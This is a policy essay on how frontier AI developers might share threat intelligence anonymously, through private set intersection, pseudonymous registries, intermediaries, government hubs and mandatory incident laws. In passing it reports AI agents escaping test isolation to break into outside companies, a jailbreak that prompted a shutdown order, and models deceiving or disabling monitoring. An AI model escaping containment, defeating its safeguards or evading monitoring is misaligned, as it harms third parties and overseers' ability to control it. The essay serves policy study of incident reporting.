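In a small group, a match can also reveal which company has an address. If B and D run the comparison directly, each knows whose list it is matching against. They could hide this by sending the scrambled lists through an intermediary, or all six could use a more elaborate version that gives only the number of lists containing each address. If A has an address and the count is two, one of the other five also has it. If C then misses the next monthly comparison and the count falls to one, A knows that the other company was C, provided nobody else has changed its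 list.

A could also cheat by adding guesses to its list, such as a dozen web addresses that imitate B's login page. A match would suggest that another member has seen an attack aimed at B, and that member is probably B. The software can't distinguish guesses from real indicators. An intermediary could demand evidence for each entry, but it would then see the data the cryptography was supposed to hide.

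### Pseudonyms and registrars

*Trusted Anonymous Data Exchange* (Allouche, Longo and colleagues, 2021) proposes a system called TRADE in which companies share threat data under pseudonyms. TRADE runs on blockchains, which are records that several organisations keep jointly so that none of them can change an entry without the others noticing.

To join, an organization shows its name, number of employees, revenue and headquarters to a registrar, a trusted body such as an ISAC or a national computer emergency response team. The registrar checks the details, creates a pseudonym for the organization and keeps the link between the organization and its pseudonym in its own database. One blockchain holds the members' profiles and rules, and another records which pseudonyms have published or read each item.

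B can attach a policy to its report, such as allowing only companies with more than 1,000 employees to read it. D's software requests a badge confirming D's size from the first blockchain and attaches the badge to a temporary identity. D can then use the badge to open the report without revealing its real identity to B. If enough registrars agree that a member has broken the rules, they can have its real name exposed.

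This last feature is TRADE's main attraction for the Forum. Pseudonyms usually make it hard to punish anyone. But under TRADE, B could complain about a leak without naming itself to the other members, and the registrars could find out who had opened the report. Temporary identities also make it harder to link several reports by the same company.

Among only six members, though, a badge can identify its holder. If F is the only one with fewer than 5,000 employees, a badge for companies of that size identifies F. B could ask only for badges that all six can obtain, but then the policy would not restrict anyone. A pseudonym also doesn't change the report's text, so D can still recognise B from details about its chips and coding assistant. Allouche and colleagues checked a formal model of the system for errors in its procedures, which is useful but does not test what readers can infer.

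TRADE also requires trusting the registrar that enrolled B. Several registrars must agree before they may expose B, but the enrolling registrar has the link in its own database the whole time, so a thief or a dishonest employee could expose B with that database alone.

### Independence and the risk of a leak

The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious candidate for an intermediary because it already has an agreement and a technical system in place. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum described both as designed to allow candid exchange. But the companies that B wants to hide from pay the Forum's staff and sit on its board.

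ASRS had a milder version of this problem, since the regulator that pilots feared was also the main source of money. According to NASA (2016), the FAA reimburses NASA for supporting the system, but NASA pays the director itself to assure independence and confidentiality. The disclosure ban also prohibits the FAA from asking for information that NASA may not disclose. The Forum could adopt a similar rule for its directors and staff, and fix its fees for several years so that no member could threaten to withhold them over a report. An outside body would be even more independent, but its staff would know less about the members' systems and so would be worse at spotting details that identify a member.

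An intermediary is also an attractive target. The spies who broke into B could learn from the intermediary's files what B knows about them and which defences failed at the other five companies. The simplest precaution is to store less. If members send 12 full accounts a year, an intermediary that keeps each one for five years would hold 60, while one that deletes each after 30 days would hold about one. Deletion also leaves less for a court to demand, although an intermediary that expects a lawsuit may have a legal duty to preserve evidence. Once B's full account is deleted, nobody can compare it with next year's attack, so the intermediary would want to keep the indicators and a redacted description.

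The Forum can't delete what its employees remember. It is small, so perhaps two or three people would know that B was the victim, and A might hire one of them a year later. If each person who knows has a 2% chance of letting the name slip, the total risk is about 6% with three people and 18% with ten. Limiting the number helps, but B then depends on very few people being discreet and available when D has an urgent question. It would not help much to have one person know the source and another see only the text, since a specialist who knows all six companies could probably recognise B from the text.

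In the earlier example, B's expected loss after redaction and stricter confidentiality was $3.85 million, compared with a benefit of $5 million. An intermediary that added a 1% chance of the full $100 million loss would raise the expected loss to about $4.85 million, so the report would be only just worth sending. If the added chance were 2%, the expected loss would exceed the benefit and B should not send it. An intermediary must therefore be very secure to be better than a direct exchange of redacted reports.

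### The SAFE proposal

On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, led by Nvidia, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The draft mainly concerns AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report cases in which an agent enters another organisation's systems without permission or exposes confidential information, along with some near misses. SAFE is the nearest thing to a new intermediary for the industry, though it would probably not cover B's stolen password.

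The sponsors of the SAFE draft promise confidentiality but say much less about anonymity. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), which announced the draft, describes confidential reporting, neutral operation and an emphasis on learning over blame, but does not mention hiding a reporter's identity. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026), a short commentary, reports that the draft lists removing identities as a principle but does not yet implement it.

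The timetable makes anonymity harder. A member would have to tell affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, and publish a preliminary report within 30 days, subject to what Cybersecurity Dive describes as security, legal and investigative constraints. Publishing the report would identify the member publicly, and the organisation that its agent broke into would have known its name for weeks. This loss of anonymity may be right for such incidents, because the victim needs to know whose agent it was. But SAFE offers a reporter a few weeks of confidentiality at most, unless one of those constraints applies.

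The sponsors present ASRS as their model, but the comparison is loose. The Linux Foundation describes ASRS as a system for analysing accidents, whereas NASA tells people not to report accidents on the ASRS form. Nvidia's Justin Boitano compared the records that SAFE members would keep, such as prompts and the actions an agent took, to an aircraft's flight recorder. Flight recorders are used in accident investigations, where everyone knows which airline was involved. ASRS instead collects a voluntary account and then destroys the original.

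In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, which runs the aviation reporting system ASRS. The participating organisations would run SAFE, and governments could only observe. Accascina does not want a government takeover. He proposes that reports stay confidential, that lessons become public by default, and that the company involved should not be the only judge of whether publication is safe. Letting others judge could expose a developer in a small group, since a lesson about an unusual system may identify whoever built it.

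SAFE is much larger than the Forum, with more than 120 organisations behind the proposal, but few of them could have built a frontier model, so the group's size would do little to hide the developer in a report about one. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had recently broken out of tests and hacked other companies, were not members of the Open Secure AI Alliance when it published the draft. Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's models hacked, helped to write it. In September the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as open for comment, so its sponsors could still add rules on identity.

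SAFE's sponsors would find legal protection harder to add. The FAA could waive penalties for pilots because it would have imposed them itself, but SAFE's sponsors have no penalties to waive. Axios reports that SAFE has no formal safe harbour for companies that disclose damaging details, and that the alliance is relying on the security profession's habit of sharing. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been very little pushback. That is encouraging, but companies find it easier to welcome a draft than to submit their first embarrassing report.

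## Government hubs

A government hub is a public body that collects threat data from companies and distributes it. Unlike SAFE's sponsors, a government has penalties it can waive, and it has intelligence that a private intermediary can't get. The hub's weakness is that the same government may also regulate, sue or prosecute the companies that report.

### What a government can add

Suppose B sends its full account of the stolen password to a national cybersecurity agency instead of the Forum. The agency asks the intelligence services about the attackers' server and learns that they have been watching it since January. A university laboratory and two hosting companies have already reported the same malicious file. The agency sends this invented warning to every organisation that uses Brand X chips:

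> Since January, foreign hackers have been stealing passwords from engineers at technology companies and research laboratories. They use a flaw in the software that manages Brand X chips to reach stored files, and copy them in small batches at weekends. Install the maker's fix tonight, and search your logs back to January for the attached server address and file hash.

If the Forum had sent the same text about one of its members, A would have had four candidates, or 2 bits of uncertainty, because B, D, E and F all use Brand X chips. If 1,000 organisations use the chips, the agency's warning leaves A with almost 10 bits, and A can't tell whether the victims include an AI developer. D, E and F still learn about the flaw, which B had to remove from its own report to protect itself.

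A also can't tell where the warning came from. The agency might have read the attackers' messages, heard from a foreign government or examined a server the police had seized. The agency can also warn D privately that D's machines have contacted the attackers' server, without mentioning B.

The warning leaves out that the attackers took a model's weights. If the agency added this, the 1,000 candidates would shrink to the few companies with weights worth stealing. The agency could tell the other five developers separately that the attackers are after AI models, but this protects B only if the agency could plausibly have learned it from someone else. If B is the only victim and the intelligence services know nothing, the agency can't hide B in a larger group without lying.

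AI developers do not yet get much of this intelligence. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, writes that knowledge of how hostile groups seek dangerous AI capabilities remains highly classified. The government could give developers more access by designating AI as critical infrastructure, its term for industries that the country can't do without. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed this in August 2026. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reports that the designation brings real-time threat intelligence, often free of charge. A former homeland security official told Johnson that he expected frontier models to qualify one day, but that agencies would fight over who was in charge.

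### What the 2015 Act covers

The main US law on sharing threat data is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies that share with the government or with each other, so it matters to the Forum even if no member contacts an agency. Sharing is voluntary. According to the text on GovInfo, the government's website for federal law, agencies may not make a grant or contract conditional on sharing, and a company is not liable for declining.

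The Act protects only two kinds of information: defensive measures, such as a rule that blocks an attack, and cyber threat indicators. A cyber threat indicator is much broader than an indicator of compromise. It is any information "necessary to describe or identify" something on a list in GovInfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. Most of B's report fits the list:

| Part of B's report | Closest item on the list |
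|---|---|
| The email that obtained the password | A method of causing a legitimate user to let attackers in unwittingly |
| The flaw in the Brand X software | A security vulnerability |
| How the attackers used the flaw | A method of exploiting a vulnerability |
| The server's address | Malicious command and control, or another attribute of the threat |
| The theft of the weights | The harm caused by an incident, including a description of what was taken |
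| The coding assistant's six-hour outage | Doubtful, since recipients can recognise the attack without it |

The word "necessary" favours redaction. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) explains that background can qualify if recipients need it to understand the threat, but that everything on a hacked computer's hard drive probably would not. B therefore has a legal as well as a commercial reason to leave out the outage.

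The Act does not require B to remove its own name. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, so B would normally have to remove the engineer's name. This rule protects individuals. A victim company's name can itself be a cyber threat indicator, for example when its customers need to know that attackers have tampered with its software.

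But whoever shares the name must do so for a cybersecurity purpose. In the two departments' example, a competitor that names a victim to sell its own product has no such purpose. Announcing the name publicly is also less likely to qualify. If A told B's customers about the theft to win their business, A would lose the Act's protection. This requirement is the closest the Act comes to non-attribution, but it's much weaker than a ban because sharing outside the Act isn't automatically illegal.

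### The Act's protections

The liability clause requires courts to promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a company for sharing or receiving a cyber threat indicator in accordance with the Act. This covers what B sends to the other members. For reports to the federal government, the clause generally applies only if B uses a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security. The two exceptions are follow-up conversations about an indicator that B has already shared and a regulated company's communications with its own federal regulator. B's discussions with the FBI can therefore be protected only if B has first submitted the indicators to Homeland Security.

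Under the clause, customers can't sue B for sending the report, but they can still sue it for letting attackers take their data. The Act also doesn't stop them from using the report as evidence. A separate programme for Protected Critical Infrastructure Information keeps submissions from being used directly in civil lawsuits without the submitter's consent, according to the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice. To qualify, B would have to show that its report concerned the security of critical infrastructure, which would be easier if AI were designated critical infrastructure.

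The antitrust exemption allows two or more companies to exchange cyber threat indicators, or help each other prevent, investigate or limit an attack, for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption is a law that courts have to apply, unlike the agencies' 2014 policy statement. It does not excuse price fixing or other violations that companies disguise as security work, so an agreement among members to boycott a particular brand would still be risky.

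Two more protections apply once the government has the information. GovInfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security* exempts it from federal, state and local public-records laws and requires officials to withhold it from the public, which a Traffic Light Protocol label can't do. Sharing the information also does not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege.

The limit on regulatory use bars federal, state, tribal and local governments from using what a company has shared to regulate its lawful activities, including through enforcement action. But agencies may use the information to help write cybersecurity rules, and B can't rely on the limit if its poor security broke a law. The government may also use the information to respond to a specific threat of death, serious bodily harm or serious economic harm, or to prosecute crimes such as espionage and the theft of trade secrets. B would presumably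 want its attackers prosecuted, but it might have to testify in public.

| Protection | B tells the other members | B uses the Homeland Security channel | B tells only the FBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lawsuits over the sharing itself | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Exemption from public-records laws | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on regulatory use | Only if a member passes it to the government | Yes | Yes |
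| Other members don't learn that B sent it | No | Yes, unless B consents | Depends on the FBI |

B also has little control over which agencies see its indicators. The Homeland Security channel must relay them automatically to the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury, and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. This gives the government a better chance of connecting B's intrusion to other intrusions. But it also gives the information to agencies that B might fear, and only the Act's limits restrain them.

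### Jailbreaks, distillation and stolen weights

The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of that system or of information on it. The definition excludes actions that only break a consumer's terms of service.

The theft of weights is an easy case because the weights are confidential information on B's machines. The two departments give the example of an engineering company that describes the types of files intruders took, to warn companies with similar assets. B's report does the same with model weights. The parts about how B trained the model or what it planned to charge for it would not qualify.

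Jailbreaks are harder to classify. A jailbreak that gets a model to reveal another customer's files threatens confidential information and probably qualifies. If a jailbreak gets the model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the developer's computers may be working as designed apart from the failed safeguard, and the threat is to people outside the computer system. A lawyer could still argue that the safeguard is a security control and the jailbreak a method of defeating it. A jailbreak that produces working malware falls in between, since the malware threatens somebody's system even if the jailbreak does not.

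Whether distillation qualifies may depend on how the copier gets access to the model. Using stolen accounts is unauthorised access. If the copier pays for its own accounts but breaks a rule against training competing models, it may have violated only the developer's terms. The exclusion refers only to consumer terms, so it might not cover a company that signed a business contract, but the developer would still have to explain how the copier's queries harmed the confidentiality of the developer's system.

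Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a membership body through which companies share threat data, thinks one could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs. But in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says the law should "absolutely" get new definitions for things such as distillation attacks. The Forum's members talk most readily about distillation, even though the Act's protection there is doubtful. They talk least readily about intrusions, where the protection is fairly clear, so a lack of legal protection can't be the main reason for their silence about them.

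### A law that keeps expiring

The Act expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, usually in temporary funding bills. By November 2026 it had lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The latest extension runs until 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

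The Act has supporters in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for it, refuses to allow a long renewal without an amendment barring the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has proposed two bills to extend the Act through fiscal year 2035. One would also have retroactively protected companies for what they shared during the 2025 lapse.

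Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that the House version of the annual defence bill includes a ten-year extension of the information sharing law but the Senate version does not. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the extension. Three weeks later, with the law still due to expire on 11 December, Bureaucracy Times described a report from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, in which experts also called for a long-term renewal.

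A lapse would be awkward for B because it can't choose when attackers break in. If it discovers the theft on 10 December, its lawyers have one day to approve a report under the Act. If it discovers the theft on 12 December and Congress has not acted, the lawyers must decide whether B should share without the antitrust exemption or the liability clause and hope Congress protects it retroactively.

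Even so, the lapses seem to have done less harm than business groups feared. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing, although the uncertainty might have discouraged companies from starting or expanding it. His members share threat data as part of their business, so they may be more likely than other companies to keep doing it. But the first lapse also fell within the first year of the Forum's exchange, which the Forum called promising. Companies that already have contracts and trusted contacts can apparently manage for a while without the Act, but a developer deciding whether to make its first embarrassing report may be more cautious.

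### Automated Indicator Sharing

The US government already operates a hub that, by default, conceals who sent each report. Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), run by the cybersecurity agency CISA within the Department of Homeland Security, collects threat indicators and distributes them to participating companies and agencies. A participant's software sends each indicator in a standard format, with separate fields for items such as an internet address or a file's hash. AIS analyses the submission and removes information that doesn't belong in it before sending it to the other participants. It does not tell them who submitted it unless the submitter consents.

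Officials know who submitted the data, so anonymity protects the submitter only from other companies. That protection is much stronger than anything the Forum could offer for the same data, because an address from B is mixed in with addresses from banks, hospitals and federal agencies. But the standard fields that exclude identifying details also exclude most of the information about what happened. D could block the attackers' server without learning that they had used it to steal a model.

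The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that participation had fallen to its lowest level since 2017, and that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Much of the drop in indicators came from one major contributor, a federal agency that stopped sending them because of security concerns. The figures therefore do not prove that anonymity fails to attract companies, but they do suggest that it isn't enough and that companies also need to get something useful back.

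CISA has also had less money and fewer staff, which Daniel blames for a decline in the alerts it publishes. A company that reports to a hub with few analysts may get anonymity but no warnings, comparisons with other cases or answers to its questions.

### Plans for an AI hub

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposes an ISAC for AI (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security with help from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber director. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry and would probably help AI companies exchange threat data and brief the government.

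In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, called the plan a "pre-decisional memo" and did not know when the center would open, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He wanted to get the center right so that companies wouldn't later feel they needed to create a separate group. Six months later, Nvidia's alliance proposed SAFE.

The White House has since turned to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump announced on 4 October 2026 to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure and civil society (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). On 15 October it held its first official meeting and adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s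 AI task force gets to work*, reports that it also commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers.

Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a system through which AI developers give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). This would cover B's stolen password. But when the task force's leaders introduced themselves to the developers, they warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". B would have to identify itself to these officials, who have not published any rule on who else would learn its name.

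The task force has taken a gentler approach to other industries. On 12 November it discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without worrying about legal consequences. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, adds that members discussed standards for how AI developers report safety incidents. They did not adopt a rule or a new legal protection for either group.

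The choice of agency could also affect what protection developers get. CISA, which runs the existing channel, has been missing from public discussions of the task force, as Geller (2026) noted in *As the White House touts its AI task force*. The 2015 Act allows the president to set up a second channel with the same protections, but not in the Department of Defense. If Michael's own department ran the new system, B might have to send its indicators to Homeland Security first to be sure the liability clause covered it. Nobody has announced where the system will be, so the task force could still avoid this.

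The task force grew out of an accord that Trump signed in September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but are not in this group, so a hub built around the accord would also have six members and much the same problem with anonymity. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* suggests that the task force and a new self-regulatory body for the industry should agree on how companies notify the government of major AI incidents. The article, by a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, also proposes that the body admit companies that use frontier models, such as banks and health-care firms. The larger membership would do little to hide a developer whose weights had been stolen.

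Hersman proposes an AI threat fusion center. Fusion centers are organisations where agencies, and sometimes companies, combine what they know about a threat. She compares the government's handling of Anthropic's Mythos model to a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went along because they had no shared set of facts. She is especially concerned about biology. Cyberattacks are common, and companies and agencies already have ways to exchange unclassified information about them, but they have no such arrangement for the misuse of AI to create biological weapons. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has made a similar proposal for a federal "fusion point".

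The value of such a center to B would depend on whether the developers met with intelligence officers together or separately. If cleared staff from all six developers met with the officers in one room, they could discuss B's intrusion in detail, but everyone there would know whose intrusion it was. If each developer dealt with the officers separately, the center could work like the agency in the invented warning, which would protect B but make the discussion less useful.

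### The order against Mythos and Fable

On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take two models offline. Anthropic had already restricted access to one of them, Mythos 5, because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The other, Fable 5, was a version of the same model with safeguards. Anthropic disputed the order, saying the reason for it was a narrow jailbreak that did not work universally. According to Hersman, Anthropic restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman describes the government's control as "seemingly punitive and arbitrary".

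The case shows how a government may respond when it learns of a jailbreak, whether or not a developer reported it. It does not show that the government punished a company for being candid, because Hersman does not attribute the order to a report by Anthropic. If B earns $20 million a day from a model, eighteen days offline would cost it $360 million. If reporting a jailbreak adds a 1% chance of such an order, the expected loss is $3.6 million, or most of the $5 million benefit in the earlier example. At 2%, the expected loss is $7.2 million, which exceeds the benefit, so B should not report.

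Anonymity would help little here. A developer could send the government a jailbreak without naming the model, but an official could try it on all six companies' models in an afternoon to find out which one it works on.

The government has a serious argument for its order. Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous for a general release, and officials who knew of a way around Fable's safeguards might have been blamed for an attack they could have prevented. If a company could block any action against a dangerous product by reporting the danger first, the hub would protect companies and leave the public at risk. The order also lasted less than three weeks.

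Hersman mainly objects to the lack of a process. A hub could keep the power to act and still tell companies in advance what would trigger an order, who would decide and how long they would have to fix the problem. B could then estimate the risk. It might report a narrow jailbreak that it could fix within two days, but it would still hesitate to report one that it couldn't.

### The European Commission and escaped agents

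In July 2026, during internal tests of their cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this, and Anthropic has disclosed that its agents left a test environment and got into other organisations' systems. In October, The Next Web reported that the European Commission was asking both companies how they contained and tested their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of them, possibly that month.

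The companies could lose far more than they would by admitting to a stolen password. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act does not cover these tests because it exempts research. If they are right, the companies may face an expensive investigation but no fine.

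Other developers may conclude that it's better to disclose less. The Commission could reply that the victims were outsiders who had not agreed to take part in a test. Hugging Face discovered an intrusion in its own systems, so silence might not have kept the matter secret. Even the FAA's waiver for pilots excludes accidents and crimes, so a regulator that ignored a break-in because the company responsible had admitted it would be more lenient than the FAA.

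B's position is different because it was the victim of an attack and its models did not harm anyone. A well-designed hub would treat reports of attacks on a developer differently from reports of harm done by its models. However, a single intrusion can fall into both categories. If the attackers got in by manipulating one of B's own AI agents, B's report would help the other members defend themselves, but a regulator would also learn from it that B had failed to control an agent.

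Aviation separates collection from enforcement by giving the reports to NASA. The 2015 Act separates them only by limiting what agencies may do with information they can all see. The task force brings the two closer together, since one of its three subcommittees deals with incident reporting and response and another with law enforcement. Its leaders could make the separation more convincing by giving the reports to staff who have no part in enforcement and are not allowed to reveal a company's name to enforcement staff.

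### Mandatory reports in California

Voluntary hubs compete with laws that require developers to report. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

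SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

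B therefore doesn't have to report the theft of its weights unless somebody gets hurt. This is a gap in the law, since months might pass before anyone used the stolen model to cause harm, and B might never learn that they had. The Forum's worry that voluntary sharing could trigger a duty to report doesn't apply to most intrusions in California.

When B does have to report, the form must include the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer's name is not on this list, but the Office can hardly check whether a developer has met its deadline without knowing who it is. The Office and the state's attorney general may pass the report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. They must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security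 and the developer's own cybersecurity. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so a journalist can't get them through a records request.

SB 53 thus gives B confidentiality but not anonymity, and it sets no fixed limit on how many officials may learn B's name. It also does not require anyone to warn D, E and F.

### Anonymous summaries of very few incidents

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The law sets no minimum number of incidents or developers that a figure must combine, but it requires the Office to leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

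Three of the four kinds of incident involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophe, and the public would probably already know about most of those. Anonymity matters mainly for the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer, because the developer may be the only one who noticed.

Suppose ten developers are subject to the law and the first summary counts one such incident. An outsider would have ten candidates for the developer involved, and a developer that had no such incident could exclude itself and have nine. If the summary adds that the model was in internal use, and only three of the ten are known to rely heavily on unreleased models, an informed reader can narrow the list to about three. If one of those three denied having the incident, two would remain. A summary based on one incident would also fail the old antitrust rule on minimum contributors, however the Office worded it.

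The Office could publish only a total for all four kinds, or hold small numbers back and combine them with the next year's. Either would protect the developer, but the public would learn little from "two incidents in two years". The Office could more usefully describe what went wrong in general terms, such as "a model disabled a program that was recording its actions", provided several developers use similar programs. To judge that, it would need staff who know the developers' systems about as well as an intermediary's specialists, who would have to make the same judgement about B's report.

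### New York's 72 hours

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to register with the state and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, so a second state will know which developer had each incident.

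The version of the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 counted the theft of a model's weights as a safety incident if the theft gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. That definition might well have covered the theft from B. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

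On 17 March, three days after shutting the attackers out, B might not yet know what they had taken, and its first report could be wrong. That uncertainty gives a company a reason to write as little as the law allows. With 15 days, B could find out more, but the other members would be exposed for longer if they were relying on officials to warn them.

Reporting to a state and sharing under the 2015 Act do not replace each other. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice state that voluntary sharing does not satisfy a legal duty to report. B might therefore have to describe the same incident to California, New York, Homeland Security and the Forum, with different protections each time. If the four versions contain different details, anyone with access to two of them may be able to work out what B removed from each.

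## Whether a small group can be candid without anonymity

Labels, intermediaries and government hubs are all meant to hide B's name from somebody. If none of these methods can reliably hide it from the other five members, B could still decide to tell those members openly. Its decision would depend on what it expects from them over many years, as well as on the downside of a single report.

### The argument for expecting silence

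The pessimistic argument has four premises:

1. The Frontier Model Forum has only six members.
2. In a group that small, a detailed report of an attack on one member identifies the victim to at least one of the others.
3. Identification costs the victim more than it gains from reporting.
4. A company that expects to lose by reporting will withhold the report.

The first premise is a fact, and the second holds for full accounts, though often not for bare indicators. The third depends on whether the news leaves the group and how much harm rivals can do. The fourth treats each report as a separate decision, but members of the Forum expect to deal with each other for years, so B might accept a loss on one report to keep receiving everyone else's.

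The opposing view is that this makes a small group better at sharing than a large one. In a small group, security engineers know each other by name and can return favours, and the group can expel a member that breaks a confidence. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic version of this view in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He studied collective goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they contributed. In a large group, one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference, so a self-interested member contributes nothing. A small group can avoid this if one member gains so much that it would provide the good alone, or if the members are few enough to notice who isn't contributing.

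The attackers have already robbed B, so nearly all the benefit of its warning goes to the others, and its report does not fit the first case. If the warning saves each of the others $10 million, the group gains $50 million, but B gets only the $5 million benefit from the earlier example. B's candour therefore depends on the others noticing what it does and responding.

Anonymity makes reciprocity difficult. If nobody knows who sent a report, nobody can return the favour or notice that a developer has sent nothing for three years. Jisc, which runs the network for British universities, points out that recipients also find it harder to trust a report from an unknown source.

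### Free-riding on a partner's security

In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) showed that two firms may refuse to share even if neither cares about its reputation. In their model, each firm spends money on security and can share a portion of what it learns. A firm is less likely to suffer a breach the more it spends and the more information it receives from the other.

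In the simplest version, a firm can replace a dollar of its own security spending with a dollar's worth of shared information. Suppose two firms would each spend $12 million on their own. If both share half of what they learn, each needs to spend only $8 million to be as secure as before, because it also gets $4 million worth of information from the other.

Suppose firm 1 stops sharing. Firm 2 has to spend $12 million again, and half of what it learns still reaches firm 1, which now needs to spend only $6 million. Firm 1 has saved $2 million by leaving more of the spending to firm 2, which economists call free-riding. Firm 2 can reason the same way, and if both stop sharing, each is back to spending $12 million. Gordon and colleagues conclude that without extra incentives, the only equilibrium is for neither firm to share anything.

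The result depends on the assumption that shared information lets the recipient spend less. But if D learns from B's report that attackers used the flaw in Brand X chips to reach a model's weights, D may well spend more on protecting its own weights. Gordon and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote and call it unrealistic. If it were true, though, their equations would give the opposite conclusion, because B would benefit from whatever D learned and passed back.

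The model is also too optimistic for the Forum because it leaves out the harm a firm may suffer from being identified and assumes that neither firm gains when the other is breached. A developer that expects to gain customers from a rival's breach has a further reason to withhold a warning.

Gordon and colleagues cite as evidence a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC. The survey can't show whether the reason was free-riding, embarrassment or not belonging to an ISAC.

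As a remedy, they also propose that the sharing organisation charge each member for the losses the others actually suffer, and pay it a fixed refund equal to the losses expected if everyone shared fully. B would then lose as much from a breach at D as D did, so it would want to warn D. Applying this to AI developers would first require putting a price on a stolen model.

### Why silence is hard to punish

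*On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) extends the problem to any number of firms. In its basic example, a firm gains G from every other firm that discloses its security information and loses L if it discloses its own. With six firms, all are better off if everyone discloses than if nobody does, as long as 5G is greater than L. But each firm would do even better by concealing its own information and reading the rest, so nobody discloses if the firms interact only once.

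Repeated sharing can change this. In the earlier figures, sending the full account under stricter confidentiality had an expected cost of $14.35 million and a benefit of $5 million, so B would lose $9.35 million by reporting. Suppose that candour from each of the five other members is worth $2 million a year to B, which makes membership worth $10 million a year. At a discount rate of 10% a year, B's future membership is worth $100 million today. If the others always found out when a member hid an intrusion, the threat of expulsion would easily persuade B to report.

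They usually won't. A member that hides a breach looks the same as one that had no breach. If the chance of discovery is q, B reports only when

q × 100 > 9.35

so q has to be above about 9%. At a chance of one in eight, B expects to lose $12.5 million by hiding the intrusion, and reports it. At one in twenty it expects to lose $5 million, and stays silent.

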